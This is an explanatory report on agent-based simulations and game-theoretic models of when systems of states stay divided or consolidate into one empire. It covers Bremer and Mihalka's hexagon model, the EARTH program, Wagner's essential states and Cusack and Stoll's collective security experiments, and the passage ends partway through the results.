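# Computer Simulations of When State Systems Stay Divided or Consolidate

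## What the models simulate, and why conquest alone ends in one state

Simulations of state systems are computer programs in which artificial states compete for territory or resources over many rounds. Researchers in international relations write them to find out when many states survive and when a few, or only one, absorb the rest. *Growing Sovereignty* (Cederman and Girardin 2005) traces this work to 1977, when Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka proposed a model of conquest on a grid of hexagons. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended the model in 1990, and Cederman began another family of models later that decade.

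A state system is a set of independent states that interact with no authority above them. Polarity is the number of great powers in the system. A multipolar system has three or more, a bipolar system has two, and a unipolar system has one. Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent states as some absorb others. Its end point is universal empire, in which one state controls everything. Unipolarity differs from universal empire because the weaker states still exist and might still combine.

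The political scientist Ernst Haas had counted eight meanings of "balance of power" by 1953, as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth note in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). Here it means a condition in which no state can dominate because others can combine against it. Balancing means allying or arming against the stronger side.

### The dispute about competition

Theorists have long disagreed about whether competition preserves many states or destroys them. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, held that states want to survive and therefore act against any state that threatens to dominate, so a balance that breaks down will form again. Robert Gilpin stressed another check: past some point, each further conquest takes more resources and yields less. The case of ancient China counts against both arguments. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International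 Politics*, compares the Chinese system of 656–221 BC with the European one of 1495–1815 and finds the same frequent war, the same sovereign territorial states and, for a time, the same balance of power. Yet Europe stayed divided, while China ended under one ruler. In Hui's account, a determined conqueror can overcome both checks by splitting the coalition against it through bribery and deceit, and by reforming its army, taxes and administration until conquest supplies the resources it uses. Its targets also have reasons not to balance against it, since each would rather leave the fighting to others, stay neutral or join the likely winner.

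Kaufman and colleagues studied eight premodern or non-European cases and similarly concluded that much of the accepted wisdom about the balance of power rests on modern Europe and fails outside it. Their finding seriously weakens the claim that balancing works everywhere, but it doesn't show which differences between the cases mattered. Nobody can test that by rerunning the history of ancient China with worse roads or better diplomats.

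### What an agent-based model is

The simulations are agent-based models, in which many separate actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, divides such a simulation into four parts: an environment, the agents in it, the rules and numerical parameters that govern them, and time. In Pepinsky's toy example of war, the environment is a flat grid and the agents are the squares that fill it. Each square picks a neighbour by comparing resources, attacks it and wins with probability 0.5, and the winner takes the loser's square. No rule in the program specifies empires, so any large states that appear are an emergent property, meaning a pattern in the whole system that comes from many small interactions. The researcher can change one rule, rerun the program as often as needed and compare the results, provided that the original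 rules were sensible, which Pepinsky doubts.

Most models of state systems repeat the same loop, and each pass through it is called an iteration. The program first picks a state that may attack, or lets every state consider attacking. A state considering an attack compares its strength with that of its neighbours and chooses a target, often the weakest. In models with diplomacy, both sides then look for allies. The program decides the war by comparing the resources on each side, usually with an element of chance, and moves land or resources from the loser to the winner. The surviving states then collect income from what they hold. A run is one complete execution of the simulation from a given starting point, and it shows endurance if more than one state is left at the end.

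Because income depends on land, a state that conquers territory in one war gains the means to fight the next. Cederman and Girardin describe this feedback as a snowball.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, give an unusually clear version of the loop. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 provinces, with 50 states at the start. In each time step every state:

1. collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces;
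2. estimates its chance of beating each neighbour and attacks the easiest one, if that chance is above one half;
3. divides its resources among all the wars it finds itself in;
4. fights, with odds that depend on the resources each side has committed;
5. takes one adjacent province if it wins, or loses one if it is beaten.

The three researchers wanted to know whether states that overrate their own strength do better than realistic ones. The overconfident states did, because they attacked more often and some of them had a run of luck. Most runs ended with a single state, which bears on the older dispute. This happened because little in the model holds conquest back. It has no defensive alliances, and provinces become independent only when their state loses its capital or when enemy land cuts them off from it.

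### Measuring consolidation

The simplest measure is the number of surviving states. It can mislead, since a world of one giant and nine villages has ten states, and so does a world of ten equals. Political scientists who study party systems met the same difficulty with large and tiny parties, and their remedy works for states too. The effective number is

N_eff = 1 / Σ(share²)

where each share is one state's fraction of the total. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the effective number is about 2.6. Ten equal states give exactly 10. A giant with 91 per cent and nine villages with 1 per cent each give about 1.2.

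The two measures can differ after a single war. In the earlier example, three states have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the second absorbs the third, two equal states remain and the effective number is 2. If the first absorbs the second, two states also remain, but their shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the effective number is only about 1.5. A count of survivors does not show that the states are evenly matched in the first case, while the smaller one has little chance of holding out in the second.

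The result also depends on whether shares are measured by area or by population. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera applied the effective number to 5,000 years of history. It fell from close to a million political units to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. Those figures imply a halving about every three centuries by area and every eight by population. Taagepera extended the curve to a single world state around the year 4000. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, put the date at around 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Because the two measures give dates thirteen centuries apart, the dates are better treated as a description of the past trend than as a forecast.

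### Conquest at fair odds

Conquest can lead to one state even if strong states have no advantage over weak ones, as a small calculation shows. This illustration and the next are original to this report, not taken from a published model.

Let two states hold a and b units of territory and fight for everything they have. The first wins with probability a/(a+b) and then holds a+b; otherwise it holds nothing. Its expected holding after the war is

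(a+b) × a/(a+b) = a

which is what it had before. A state with 5 provinces that fights a state with 3 will hold all 8 five times out of eight and none three times out of eight, and the average is 5. The war is a fair bet for both sides.

Each war in the model eliminates a state, and no new states form. If it starts with 50 states, only one is left after 49 wars. As long as wars continue, the model is therefore certain to end with a single universal empire. Probability theorists call this kind of outcome an absorbing state, meaning a condition that a process cannot leave once it enters ("state" here does not mean a government).

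Chance decides which state ends up with the empire, and each state's probability of winning equals its share of the world at the start. This is because a state's expected holding stays the same through any number of wars, and at the end it holds either everything or nothing. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the smallest state wins the whole world one time in five, whatever the order of the wars. If it first fights the middle state, it wins with probability 0.4, then meets the largest on equal terms and wins with probability 0.5, so its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it waits while the other two fight, it faces a rival with 0.8 of the world and again wins with probability 0.2.

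Smaller stakes only slow consolidation. In a world like Pepinsky's, where a coin toss decides who gets a single square, each state's expected holdings also stay constant, but a finite grid still ends up with one owner if the fighting never stops. Most published models give the stronger side better odds, which helps whoever leads early, but the outcome is certain even without that advantage because elimination is permanent.

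### Adding break-up

Real states also split, through secession, civil war or collapse. Let N be the number of states and L the total territory. Suppose that each unit of territory gives rise to new states at a rate σ, and that each existing state faces a rate ω of being absorbed by another. Then

dN/dt = σL − ωN

The first term is the number of states born each year and the second the number that disappear. The two are equal when

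N* = σL/ω

and the system moves towards that number from above or below. With L = 100, σ = 0.01 and ω = 0.1 a year, one new state appears each year and each existing state has roughly a one-in-ten chance of disappearing. The resting point is N* = 10. A world that starts with 50 states at first loses five a year and gains one. The full solution is N(t) = N* + (N₀ − N*)e^(−ωt), where N₀ is the starting number, and it gives about 25 states after ten years, 15 after twenty and 12 after thirty.

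It matters that σ is a rate per unit of territory rather than per state. If every state split at the same fixed rate, splits and disappearances would both be proportional to N, and the number of states would dwindle or grow without limit unless the two rates matched exactly. When the rate depends on territory, a world of few large states produces as many splits as a world of many small ones but has fewer states left to absorb, so the number of states rises again.

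The formula does not stop at N = 1. When σ is zero, the number of states falls past one towards zero, although no other state is left to absorb the last one. A crude fix is to write ω(N − 1) in the second term, which moves the resting point in the example from 10 to 11. The formula also treats all states alike, so its ten states could be ten equals or one very large state and nine tiny ones. It also describes an average, and any single run would vary around it.

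A full simulation with both conquest and secession behaves similarly. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* starts with 37, 61 or 91 independent villages on a hexagonal grid. Villages conquer their neighbours and form chiefdoms, which break up when subordinate villages rebel. In one setting the chance of victory is proportional to power, as in the fair-odds illustration, so a chiefdom twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three. Within 50 to 100 simulated years, the largest chiefdom's share of the villages, the model's main measure of size, settles around a steady average, while individual chiefdoms keep rising and collapsing. In another setting, where strength counts for more, one chiefdom occasionally takes in every village. Such unions last for up to 35 per cent of a run before breaking up.

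Break-up also makes it harder to interpret Taagepera's long decline in the number of states. The number might have fallen because states kept absorbing one another with little break-up to offset it. It might equally have fallen because better roads and administration made large states less likely to split, which lowered the number at which absorption and break-up balance. Only the first process leads by itself to a single world state.

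### Brakes on conquest

Later models add several constraints that slow the basic cycle of conquest. Much of the difference between their results comes from which constraints they include and how strong those constraints are.

Alliances change the odds of conquest. At fair odds, a state with 5 provinces beats a state with 3 five times in eight, but if a third state with 2 provinces joins the defender, the attacker's chance drops to one half. Johnson and colleagues noticed that attackers in their model ganged up without any agreement, because several of them picked the same weak neighbour at the same moment. Defenders did not combine in this way, since helping one another would have required some way to coordinate and to stop free-riders. A modeller who wants defensive alliances therefore has to build them into the model, and the rule for who helps whom can decide the result.

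War can also destroy part of what the sides are fighting over. If a fifth of the combined territory's value is lost, the winner of the war between 5 and 3 ends up with 6.4 instead of 8, and the attacker's expected holding falls from 5 to 4. This restrains conquest only if the model's states take the losses into account when deciding whether to attack. If they ignore them, the system still ends in one state. In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, higher expected losses make an attack less likely. In Cederman and Girardin's model, by contrast, conquest involves no losses and always succeeds.

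Distance limits what a conqueror gains from land it already holds. In an example from Cederman and Girardin, each province produces one unit, the tax rate is one half, and every step of distance cuts the yield by a fifth. A capital that taxes its provinces directly then gets 0.4 units from a province next door, 0.32 from one two steps away and about 0.05 from one ten steps away. Even an endless line of provinces in one direction would bring in no more than 2 units, so beyond some point new land adds border to defend and almost no income. Better transport weakens this effect, and Cederman and Girardin model technical progress by letting the capital's reach grow over time.

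Alliances, costs and distance can each stop conquest while several states survive, because no state finds an attack worthwhile. Break-up, by contrast, continues even after a universal empire has formed, and its strength depends on how states hold together internally. In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, when a paramount chief dies, a random number of subordinate villages can leave without a war. The two parameters that most influenced the size of the largest chiefdom were the average reign, set at 5, 10 or 20 years, and how reliably the stronger side won.

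## 1977–1992: Hexagon worlds of power-seeking states

Bremer and Mihalka published their 1977 model as *Machiavelli in Machina*. The subtitle, *Politics among Hexagons*, echoes Hans Morgenthau's *Politics among Nations*, a standard realist textbook. Realists hold that states pursue power because no authority above them will protect them. Bremer and Mihalka turned Realpolitik, the foreign policy that follows from this view, into rules for a program. On a grid of squares, a modeller must decide whether two squares that meet only at a corner are neighbours. With hexagons, the question doesn't arise because any two that touch share a whole side.

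Richard Stoll extended the model in *System and State in International Politics* (1987), a simulation of balancing among states with no common authority. In the same year Thomas Cusack, working in Berlin, wrote the project outline *Exploring Alternative Realpolitik Theses* (Cusack 1987), which gave the extended program its name, EARTH. Stoll and Cusack (1990) gave the work a book-length treatment in *Exploring Realpolitik*, arguing that the key concepts of Realpolitik are vague and that a simulation built on them is a good way to find out what they imply. To program states that "balance," for example, a modeler has to specify when they do so and against whom, details that a theorist can leave out.

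### How EARTH works

EARTH starts with 98 states in seven rows of fourteen. Each iteration deals with one dispute. The program first selects a possible attacker at random, with each state's chance proportional to its power. If all 98 states are equally strong, each has a chance of about 1 per cent, while a state with a fifth of the world's power has a chance of one in five. A stronger state therefore gets more chances to attack, and it is also more likely to win when it does.

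The attacker then picks its weakest neighbour as the target. This rule favours large states, even apart from any advantage in fighting, because they tend to have more neighbours to choose from. A state of one hexagon has at most six neighbours, while a compact state of seven hexagons can have twelve. If the neighbours' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the weakest of six averages about 1.4 and the weakest of twelve about 0.8. A state that expands therefore keeps finding easier targets as long as its neighbours stay small.

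Next, the two sides look for allies in up to three rounds. Each tries to form a minimum winning coalition, an alliance just strong enough to win. The idea comes from the political scientist William Riker, who argued that extra members only take a share of the spoils.

If the dispute leads to war, chance decides the outcome, with odds weighted by power. Whether minimum coalitions make sense therefore depends on how much a small advantage in power raises the chance of victory. If the odds are strictly proportional to power, a coalition of strength 11 beats one of strength 10 only 52 per cent of the time, so a bare majority gives almost no advantage. If the odds depend on each side's strength raised to the eighth power, the same coalition wins 68 per cent of the time.

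War reduces the power of the states that fought. The losers also give up reparations and territory. The program then adds growth to the power of the surviving states, and states can also break up if the researcher has switched on the civil war phase. Finally, the program checks whether a single state controls the whole map. If one does, the run ends in universal empire. Otherwise, a new iteration begins unless the run has reached a limit that the researcher set in advance.

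Cederman and Girardin point out that all these models are restricted to states with sharp borders and two levels, a capital and the provinces it rules directly. Following Gilpin, they distinguish the rise and fall of particular states from changes in what kinds of actor exist. Hexagon worlds can show states rising and falling, but they cannot produce a feudal kingdom that rules through half-independent lords, or turn one into a modern state.

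### Misjudged power

EARTH adds random errors to each state's estimates of other states' strength, so a state may attack a neighbour that is stronger than it looks or leave a weak one alone.

Such errors need not cancel out, even if the estimates are correct on average. Suppose an attacker has six neighbours, each with a true power of 10, and its estimates of their power have a standard deviation of 1. If it chooses the neighbour that looks weakest, that neighbour will appear to have a power of about 8.7 on average. An attacker with a power of 9 will therefore often believe it has found a weaker target, although all six neighbours are stronger than it is. With twelve neighbours, the weakest-looking one appears to have a power of about 8.4.

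This happens because the attacker tends to pick the neighbour it has underrated most. Johnson and colleagues later deliberately gave some of their states an inflated view of their own strength, but in a world like EARTH, unbiased states can behave in much the same way because they have several neighbours to choose from.

### Four kinds of state

EARTH lets the researcher choose how states make decisions. The simplest kind of state, the primitive power seeker, fights or joins a war when it estimates that its side will be stronger. It does not consider what the world will look like after the war.

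A power balancer considers how a war would change the distribution of power. It sides against a state that threatens to become dominant, even if the immediate gain is small.

The expected-utility state, which Stoll and Cusack also call "rational", weighs what it could win against what it could lose. A simple version of the calculation is

expected gain = pG − (1 − p)L − C

where p is the chance of victory, G the gain from winning, L the loss from defeat and C the cost of fighting, which the state pays either way. With p = 0.6, G = 2, L = 2 and C = 0.5, the result is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the state stays at peace. A primitive power seeker with the same 60 per cent chance would attack. In this example the rational state needs a chance of at least 62.5 per cent.

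In 1994, Cusack and Stoll published experiments on collective security states, which start no wars and defend any state that is attacked.

The primitive power seeker matters most for the theory. A world of such states tests a bolder claim than Waltz's, that a balance can form even though no state wants one, because the victim of an attack can find partners who expect to profit from joining the defense. One chapter of Stoll and Cusack's book is titled "The Automatic Stabilization Model".

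### One dispute from start to finish

This example is invented, including the percentages, but it follows EARTH's phases. All the states are primitive power seekers. Aster has 12 of the world's total power of 200, so it has a 6 per cent chance of being the attacker, and the program draws it. Its two weakest neighbours are Cedar, with a power of 7, and Birch, with 8. Aster estimates Cedar's power at 7.5 and Birch's at 6.5, so it picks Birch, although Cedar is weaker.

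1. Birch looks for allies. It needs more than 4 units to outweigh Aster and recruits Elm, which has 5. The defenders now have 13 against 12.
2. Aster needs more than 1 unit. Fir, with 6, is the smallest state willing to join, and the attackers now have 18 against 13.
3. Birch turns to Cedar, whose 7 units would give the defenders 20 against 18. But Cedar overestimates Aster's power at 15 and so believes the attackers have 21. It expects to end up on the weaker side and stays out.

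The war goes ahead at 18 against 13. With odds proportional to power, the attackers have a 58 per cent chance, and they win.

Each of the four states loses a tenth of its power in the war. The losers then hand over a tenth of what they have left, 1.17 units in total, which Aster and Fir divide in proportion to their original strength. Birch held two hexagons of equal value and gives one to Aster. After growth of 2 per cent, Aster has 15.1 units, Fir 5.9, Elm 4.1 and Birch 3.3.

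Aster's chance of being drawn as the next attacker has risen from 6 to about 7.5 per cent, and Birch is now a much easier target.

Fir was on the winning side but ended the war slightly weaker, because it lost 0.6 in the fighting and received only 0.39 in reparations. An expected-utility state that foresaw this would have refused to join, since defeat would have been even worse. Without Fir, Aster would have had 12 units of power against 13 and, as a primitive power seeker, would have had no reason to attack.

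Cedar stayed out because it mistakenly thought Aster was too strong. If Cedar had been a power balancer, the same mistake would have been a reason to join the defence, and its 7 units would have given the defenders the advantage. The harm an error does therefore depends on the state's decision rule.

### What the experiments found

Stoll and Cusack examined both system endurance and state survival. A system can endure even when few of its states survive, as when a run starts with 98 states and ends with five, or about one in twenty.

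*The management of power in a warring state system*, a related simulation study, compared how well balancing, collective security and laissez-faire preserved the system and its individual states. The results tended to favour the Idealist position, which is associated with collective security, on both counts. This is evidence against the realist view that self-interested balancing is the best protection available. But the finding is relative, and would be the same whether collective security raised the rate of endurance from 70 to 90 per cent or from 5 to 20.

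Absolute figures for worlds made up only of self-interested states are much harder to find. Cederman and Girardin give no results for the 1977 model or the 1990 book. Cusack and Zimmer's 1989 article, *Realpolitik and the Bases of Multistate System Endurance*, examines what endurance depends on, but later accounts such as Cederman and Girardin's do not repeat its figures. Readers would need to consult the original studies for the share of runs in which several states survived, the number of iterations the systems lasted and the settings that mattered most.

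*Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* criticises most of the early work on large polities, including the 1977 and 1990 models, for relying on a small number of runs. Because chance affects each run, a few runs give only a rough estimate of how often a state system endures. If it endures in seven runs out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. With seventy out of a hundred, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent.

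The iteration limit also affects the rate of endurance. If a system has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing into universal empire in each iteration, about 37 per cent of runs will still have several states after 1,000 iterations, but only about 14 per cent after 2,000. A high rate of endurance could therefore mean that the states have reached a real balance, or only that the researcher stopped the program before the last wars. To tell which, one would have to check whether the rate of collapse falls towards zero as a run goes on.

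EARTH also ends a run once a universal empire forms, even when civil war is switched on. Under this rule, the chiefdom model in *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* would have stopped when all the villages first united, and the run would have counted as a collapse, although those unions later broke up. EARTH's rate of endurance therefore measures how often a system never falls under one ruler, a stricter test than whether several states exist at a given date.

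### Wars at the same time

EARTH settles each dispute before the next one begins. Gavan Duffy questioned this in *Concurrent Interstate Conflict Simulations* (1992), presenting a parallel version of the program that allowed several wars at once. Duffy's results cast doubt on some of the earlier findings.

A state's chances might depend on whether it fights its enemies one at a time or all at once. Suppose the odds in a war are proportional to power, and a state with a power of 12 has three hostile neighbours with 5 each. If it fights them one after another, with its full strength each time, it has a 71 per cent chance in each war and a 35 per cent chance of winning all three. If it fights them together and divides its forces equally, it has 4 against 5 on each front, and its chance of winning all three wars falls to about 9 per cent.

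A simulation that allows only one war at a time can overstate a would-be conqueror's chances, because the conqueror never has to fight on two fronts. It can also overstate how well the balance of power works, because every potential ally is free to help. When wars overlap, a neighbour that would have saved the victim may already be fighting somewhere else. Simultaneous wars could in principle make a system last longer or collapse sooner, depending on how often large states provoke several enemies at once and how much weak states depend on outside help.

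Cusack and Stoll thought the two versions were difficult to compare directly. One obstacle is that an iteration can include more wars in one version than in the other. If each war eliminates at most one state, EARTH needs at least 97 iterations to get from 98 states to one. With simultaneous wars, 98 states could fight 49 wars in a single iteration, so lasting 500 iterations in one program is not necessarily equivalent to lasting 500 in the other.

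Unlike a serial program, a parallel one also needs rules that determine how a state splits its forces between fronts, whether it can join an ally while under attack itself, and who gets a hexagon that two victors claim at once. Any of these rules could change the results, separately from the effect of overlapping wars. To isolate the effect of timing, a modeller could restrict the parallel program to one war per iteration, check that it reproduces the serial results, and then lift only that restriction.

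## From 1986: Game theory on when no state can be eliminated

Repeated runs of a program like EARTH can only estimate how often a state system endures. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can sometimes provide a proof. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) modelled world politics as a game for several players in which nobody can enforce a promise. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed a fuller theory in their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*. All four researchers looked for distributions of power under which every state can secure its own survival.

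The basic model makes three assumptions. The world's resources add up to a fixed total, and states fight over these resources and use them to fight. A coalition that holds more than half of the total is certain to defeat everyone else. States want first to survive and then to hold as much as they can. If the total is 100, a single state with 51 can therefore absorb the whole world.

Ordeshook and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A world has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if each state's holdings also stay the same, apart from changes caused by uneven economic growth. Three states could take provinces from one another for centuries and still have system stability, as long as none disappeared.

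### Essential states

A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. According to the theory, other states can eliminate a state that is not essential, but an essential state can always find a partner that needs it. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

Suppose three states hold 40, 35 and 25 units. None has more than 50 alone, but any two do together, so all three are essential. Now suppose four states hold 40, 35, 20 and 5. The smallest never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, because it and the largest together have only 45, and any two of the other three already win without it. The others can therefore divide it among themselves. Even if the largest takes all 5 units, it has only 45, so its rivals have no reason to defend the smallest state.

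The same reasoning gives a simple test for any world of four states in which none holds half of the total power. The smallest state is essential if and only if it and the largest together hold at least half. If the states hold 40, 25, 20 and 15, the smallest and largest together hold 55, so the smallest is safe. If they hold 28, 27, 25 and 20, the smallest and largest together hold only 48, so the smallest is not safe, even though power is spread more evenly.

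This test is unnecessary with three states. If none of them has half the total, any two together have more than half, so all three are essential. Two states are safe from each other only if each has exactly 50. Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five states with a fixed total can all be stable, but that three-state systems are, in a well-defined sense, the most stable. Waltz had argued that two-state systems are.

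### How a threatened state survives

An essential state can still come under attack. In the world of 40, 35 and 25, the two larger states are strong enough to overrun the third, but they have trouble dividing it. If either ends up with more than 50, it can turn on the other and win. The only division that destroys the third state and leaves both attackers safe gives them exactly 50 each.

Conquest takes time in Wagner's game, so a state attacked by two others can resist one and let the other advance. As the unopposed attacker approaches half of the world's resources, its partner has to change sides or become the next victim. The first victim loses territory but survives. How much it keeps depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the other states need to redirect theirs. Wagner suggests the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the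 division of Germany as a possible real example.

Wagner concludes that conflicts of interest make a system more stable, because each attacker has to fear its partner's gains, and that binding agreements may make it less stable. If the two larger states could sign an enforceable treaty to finish with 55 and 45 and then leave each other in peace, they could safely destroy the third. Riker's theory of coalitions assumed such agreements were possible, and Wagner regards this as its real flaw. States that can bind themselves might also merge peacefully, as in later models of voluntary union.

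Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that a threatened state could do better by giving up resources immediately. If three states hold 40, 35 and 25 units, the third can give 10 to the first, which brings the first up to half the total and leaves 50, 35 and 15. The third would have to give up 15 units to bring the second state up to half.

After the transfer, nobody can profit from a war:

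- The first state faces a combined 50 and cannot beat the other two.
- The other two cannot beat the first either.
- The second state will not help the first attack the third, because any gain would carry the first past half.
- If the second attacks the third alone, the third can surrender one unit to the first, which can then destroy the second.

The new distribution has resource stability, whereas the original had only system stability. Three equal states would also lack resource stability, since any two could threaten the third. Wagner likewise found that, among the distributions that lead to peace, the more stable ones are unequal.

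But the transfer works only if it is complete before the second state can respond. Wagner argues that if the second state can make a counter-offer, it and the third state will prefer to join forces against the first.

### Why the theory is more hopeful than the simulations

Universal empire was certain in the fair-odds illustration because every war eliminated a state. The theory avoids this by making the risk to an essential state exactly zero. A coalition with 51 units always beats one with 49, so no state can take over the world through a run of luck. If the odds were proportional to power, a leader with 50 units would have an even chance of defeating the other two states and taking everything.

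Its states also look further ahead than EARTH's primitive power seekers, since each considers what its partner could do to it after the victory.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, make the modest claim that anarchy produces stability in at least one world, though an abstract one. A working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compares this world to the frictionless planes of elementary physics. One such example is enough to refute the view that independent states always need some outside restraint to survive, but it doesn't show how closely real states resemble those in the model.

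The basic model leaves out growth, the cost of war and geography, but Ordeshook and colleagues add all three in their book, along with preventive war. Growth matters because the peaceful distribution of 50, 35 and 15 depends on an exact tie. If the leader's resources grow by 3 per cent in a year and the others' by 2, the leader has 51.5 against their combined 51 and can conquer both. A distribution of 40, 35 and 25 is less fragile, since at the same rates the largest state would need about 42 years to pass half of the total. But its rivals could foresee this and would have a reason to attack first.

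Misjudged power is harder to accommodate because game theorists normally assume that everyone knows all the features of the game (complete information). Errors like those in EARTH can end the 50–35–15 peace without any change in real power, because a leader that wrongly believes it has 51 units will start a war it cannot win.

### Seven human players

Real people might not reason like the states in these proofs. Niou and Ordeshook published *An Experimental Test of a Theory of the Balance of Power* in 1988. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) tested the propositions in a seven-player simulation of realist politics that people played over the Internet. Van Belle could run a very large number of games quickly online, then compare the distributions of power that arose during play with the number of players left at the end.

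If all seven players hold equal shares, any four of them have 57 per cent and win, while any three have 43 per cent and lose. Every player can therefore turn a group of three into a majority, so under the theory none should be eliminated as long as they stay equal. The players' world was deliberately messier than the one in the proofs, and Van Belle describes the experiment as an intermediate step between formal theory and real politics.

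Van Belle turned four propositions about power, the number of actors and stability into five hypotheses. Analyzing how each factor related to stability gave clear statistical results, but analyzing the factors together produced what Van Belle calls "a modest surprise". The article ends by suggesting changes to both theory and research, so the experiment doesn't simply confirm the game theorists' claims.

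### When power shifts over time

In later models, the results depend heavily on whether the balance of strength can change. Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* analyses three players who bargain once, with complete information. They always avoid war, but the threat of war shapes their alliances. A stronger ally makes threats against the outsider more effective but also demands a larger share of the gains, so players sometimes join the weaker side (balancing) and sometimes the stronger side (bandwagoning).

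The result changes when the game continues over time. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, let military strength vary partly at random and partly with how much each country consumes. In their model, if countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads through the whole network.

Patience can lead to war, as a simple example shows. Two states dispute an income of 10 a year. The first would win a war for all of it with probability 0.6 this year, but only 0.4 from next year on. Fighting now would cost it 10, once, and bring in an expected 6 a year. If it keeps the peace, its rival can offer it at most the full 10 this year. After that it can expect only 4 a year, because nothing would hold the rival to a promise of more. Over five years, peace is worth more to the first state than war, 26 against 20, but over twenty years war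 is worth more, 110 against 86.

Krainin and Wiseman find that when countries are less patient, peace is easier to sustain if the countries are equally strong or if some mechanism preserves existing inequalities. Adding or removing countries has no consistent effect, whereas Wagner treats systems of three as special. Their conclusion concerns war rather than the number of survivors, and a war that spreads everywhere need not leave a single winner.

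*Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) also lets power change, but its states have fixed friends and enemies. Each state first provides for its own survival, then divides its remaining power between helping friends and attacking enemies. Its future power depends on how safe it is. The process almost surely settles into an equilibrium, in which no state can do better by changing only its own allocation. Power ends up higher on average and more equal when a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is too.

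Applied to data from the Second World War, the static version of the model was more than 70 per cent accurate each year in predicting which countries would be safe. The significance of that accuracy depends on how many countries were safe. If 70 per cent were, always guessing "safe" would be right 70 per cent of the time.

The clearest result on universal empire comes from Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*. Their rulers can attack neighbouring kingdoms one at a time, and each winner takes everything the loser has. A ruler with resources x beats one with resources y with probability

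p = x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

where γ measures how strongly resources affect victory. At γ = 1, this is the fair-odds rule. At γ = 2, a ruler with 5 units who fights one with 3 expects to hold about 5.9 on average, and at γ = 0.5 only about 4.5.

If γ is above 1 and there are at least three kingdoms, every ruler does best to keep attacking until no opponent is left, so the game always ends with a single ruler. Even weak rulers attack, because waiting would leave them facing a larger enemy. For example, if γ is 2, a ruler with 2 units facing two rivals with 4 each has about a 14 per cent chance of beating both in succession, but only a 6 per cent chance of beating the winner if the rivals fight first. If γ is 0.5, the chances are 23 and 33 per cent, so it is better to wait. Several kingdoms can then coexist, but only if the threat of further wars deters each ruler from starting one.

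These rulers plan as far ahead as Wagner's states, yet they destroy one another, so foresight alone is not enough to keep a system divided. Even when γ is very large and the richer side wins almost every war, much as in Wagner's model, the outcome is still one empire. The crucial differences are that these rulers cannot form alliances and that the loser disappears at once. A victim has no time to play one attacker off against another, and no third ruler can step in to save it.

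Outside help has often mattered in real wars, according to *Intervention and Peace* (2017). Outside powers can support the weaker side for decades, as in Vietnam, and Britain did much the same on the European continent for centuries. Conflicts without such intervention are typically short. Intervention may help the weaker side survive, but it often makes the war long and bloody.

Losses from war can also deter the rulers in *The Strategy of Conquest*, where Dziubiński and colleagues let each war destroy a fraction of the combined resources. Small losses do not change the outcome, while very large ones make every war unprofitable. With intermediate losses, a poor kingdom between two richer ones can keep the peace between them, which is one explanation of why buffer states survive.

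## 1994: What happens when some states always defend the victim

In the games above, a state helps a threatened neighbour only when that serves its own survival. Under collective security, by contrast, states give up conquest and promise in advance to defend any state that is attacked. Woodrow Wilson championed the idea during the First World War, and it became the basis of the League of Nations. Realists doubt that states would keep such a promise, or that those that did would survive.

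A simulation can test the doubt about survival, because the modeller can program some states to keep the promise to defend the victim. The results of Cusack's 1989 study, *The management of power in a warring state system*, tended to favour collective security, but comparing policies doesn't show how many states must follow the best one for it to work. Cusack and Stoll took up that question in 1994 in *Collective Security and State Survival in the Interstate System*.

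### The 3,240 runs

Cusack and Stoll filled EARTH's map with a mix of expected-utility states, which attack when they expect to gain, and collective security states, called defenders below. Defenders never attack and always help the target of an attack if it asks.

The two researchers varied seven settings and ran every possible combination:

| Setting | Levels | Effect on endurance |
|---|---|---|
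| Mix of defenders and expected-utility states | 10 | Higher with many defenders, slightly lower with a few |
| Error in estimates of power | 3 | Lower with larger errors |
| Inequality of power at the start | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Cost of war | 3 | Higher when war costs more |
| Reparations | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Differences in growth | 2 | Lower when growth is unequal |
| Random seed | 2 | Only a check on chance |

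A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of chance events, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds can have different wars and winners. Multiplying the levels gives 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 3,240 runs, or 324 for each mix of states.

This design largely resolves the complaint that early researchers drew conclusions from a handful of runs. Each combination of settings has only two runs, too few to learn much about that combination, but each level of each setting appears in hundreds. The settings are also uncorrelated. For example, costly war occurs equally often with every number of defenders, so it cannot explain an apparent effect of the defenders.

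### How often the system endured

Several states survived in a little over 40 per cent of the runs, and the rest ended in universal empire. Without any defenders, several states survived in 36.7 per cent of runs (119 of 324). The other nine mixes must therefore have averaged about 41 per cent, a modest improvement.

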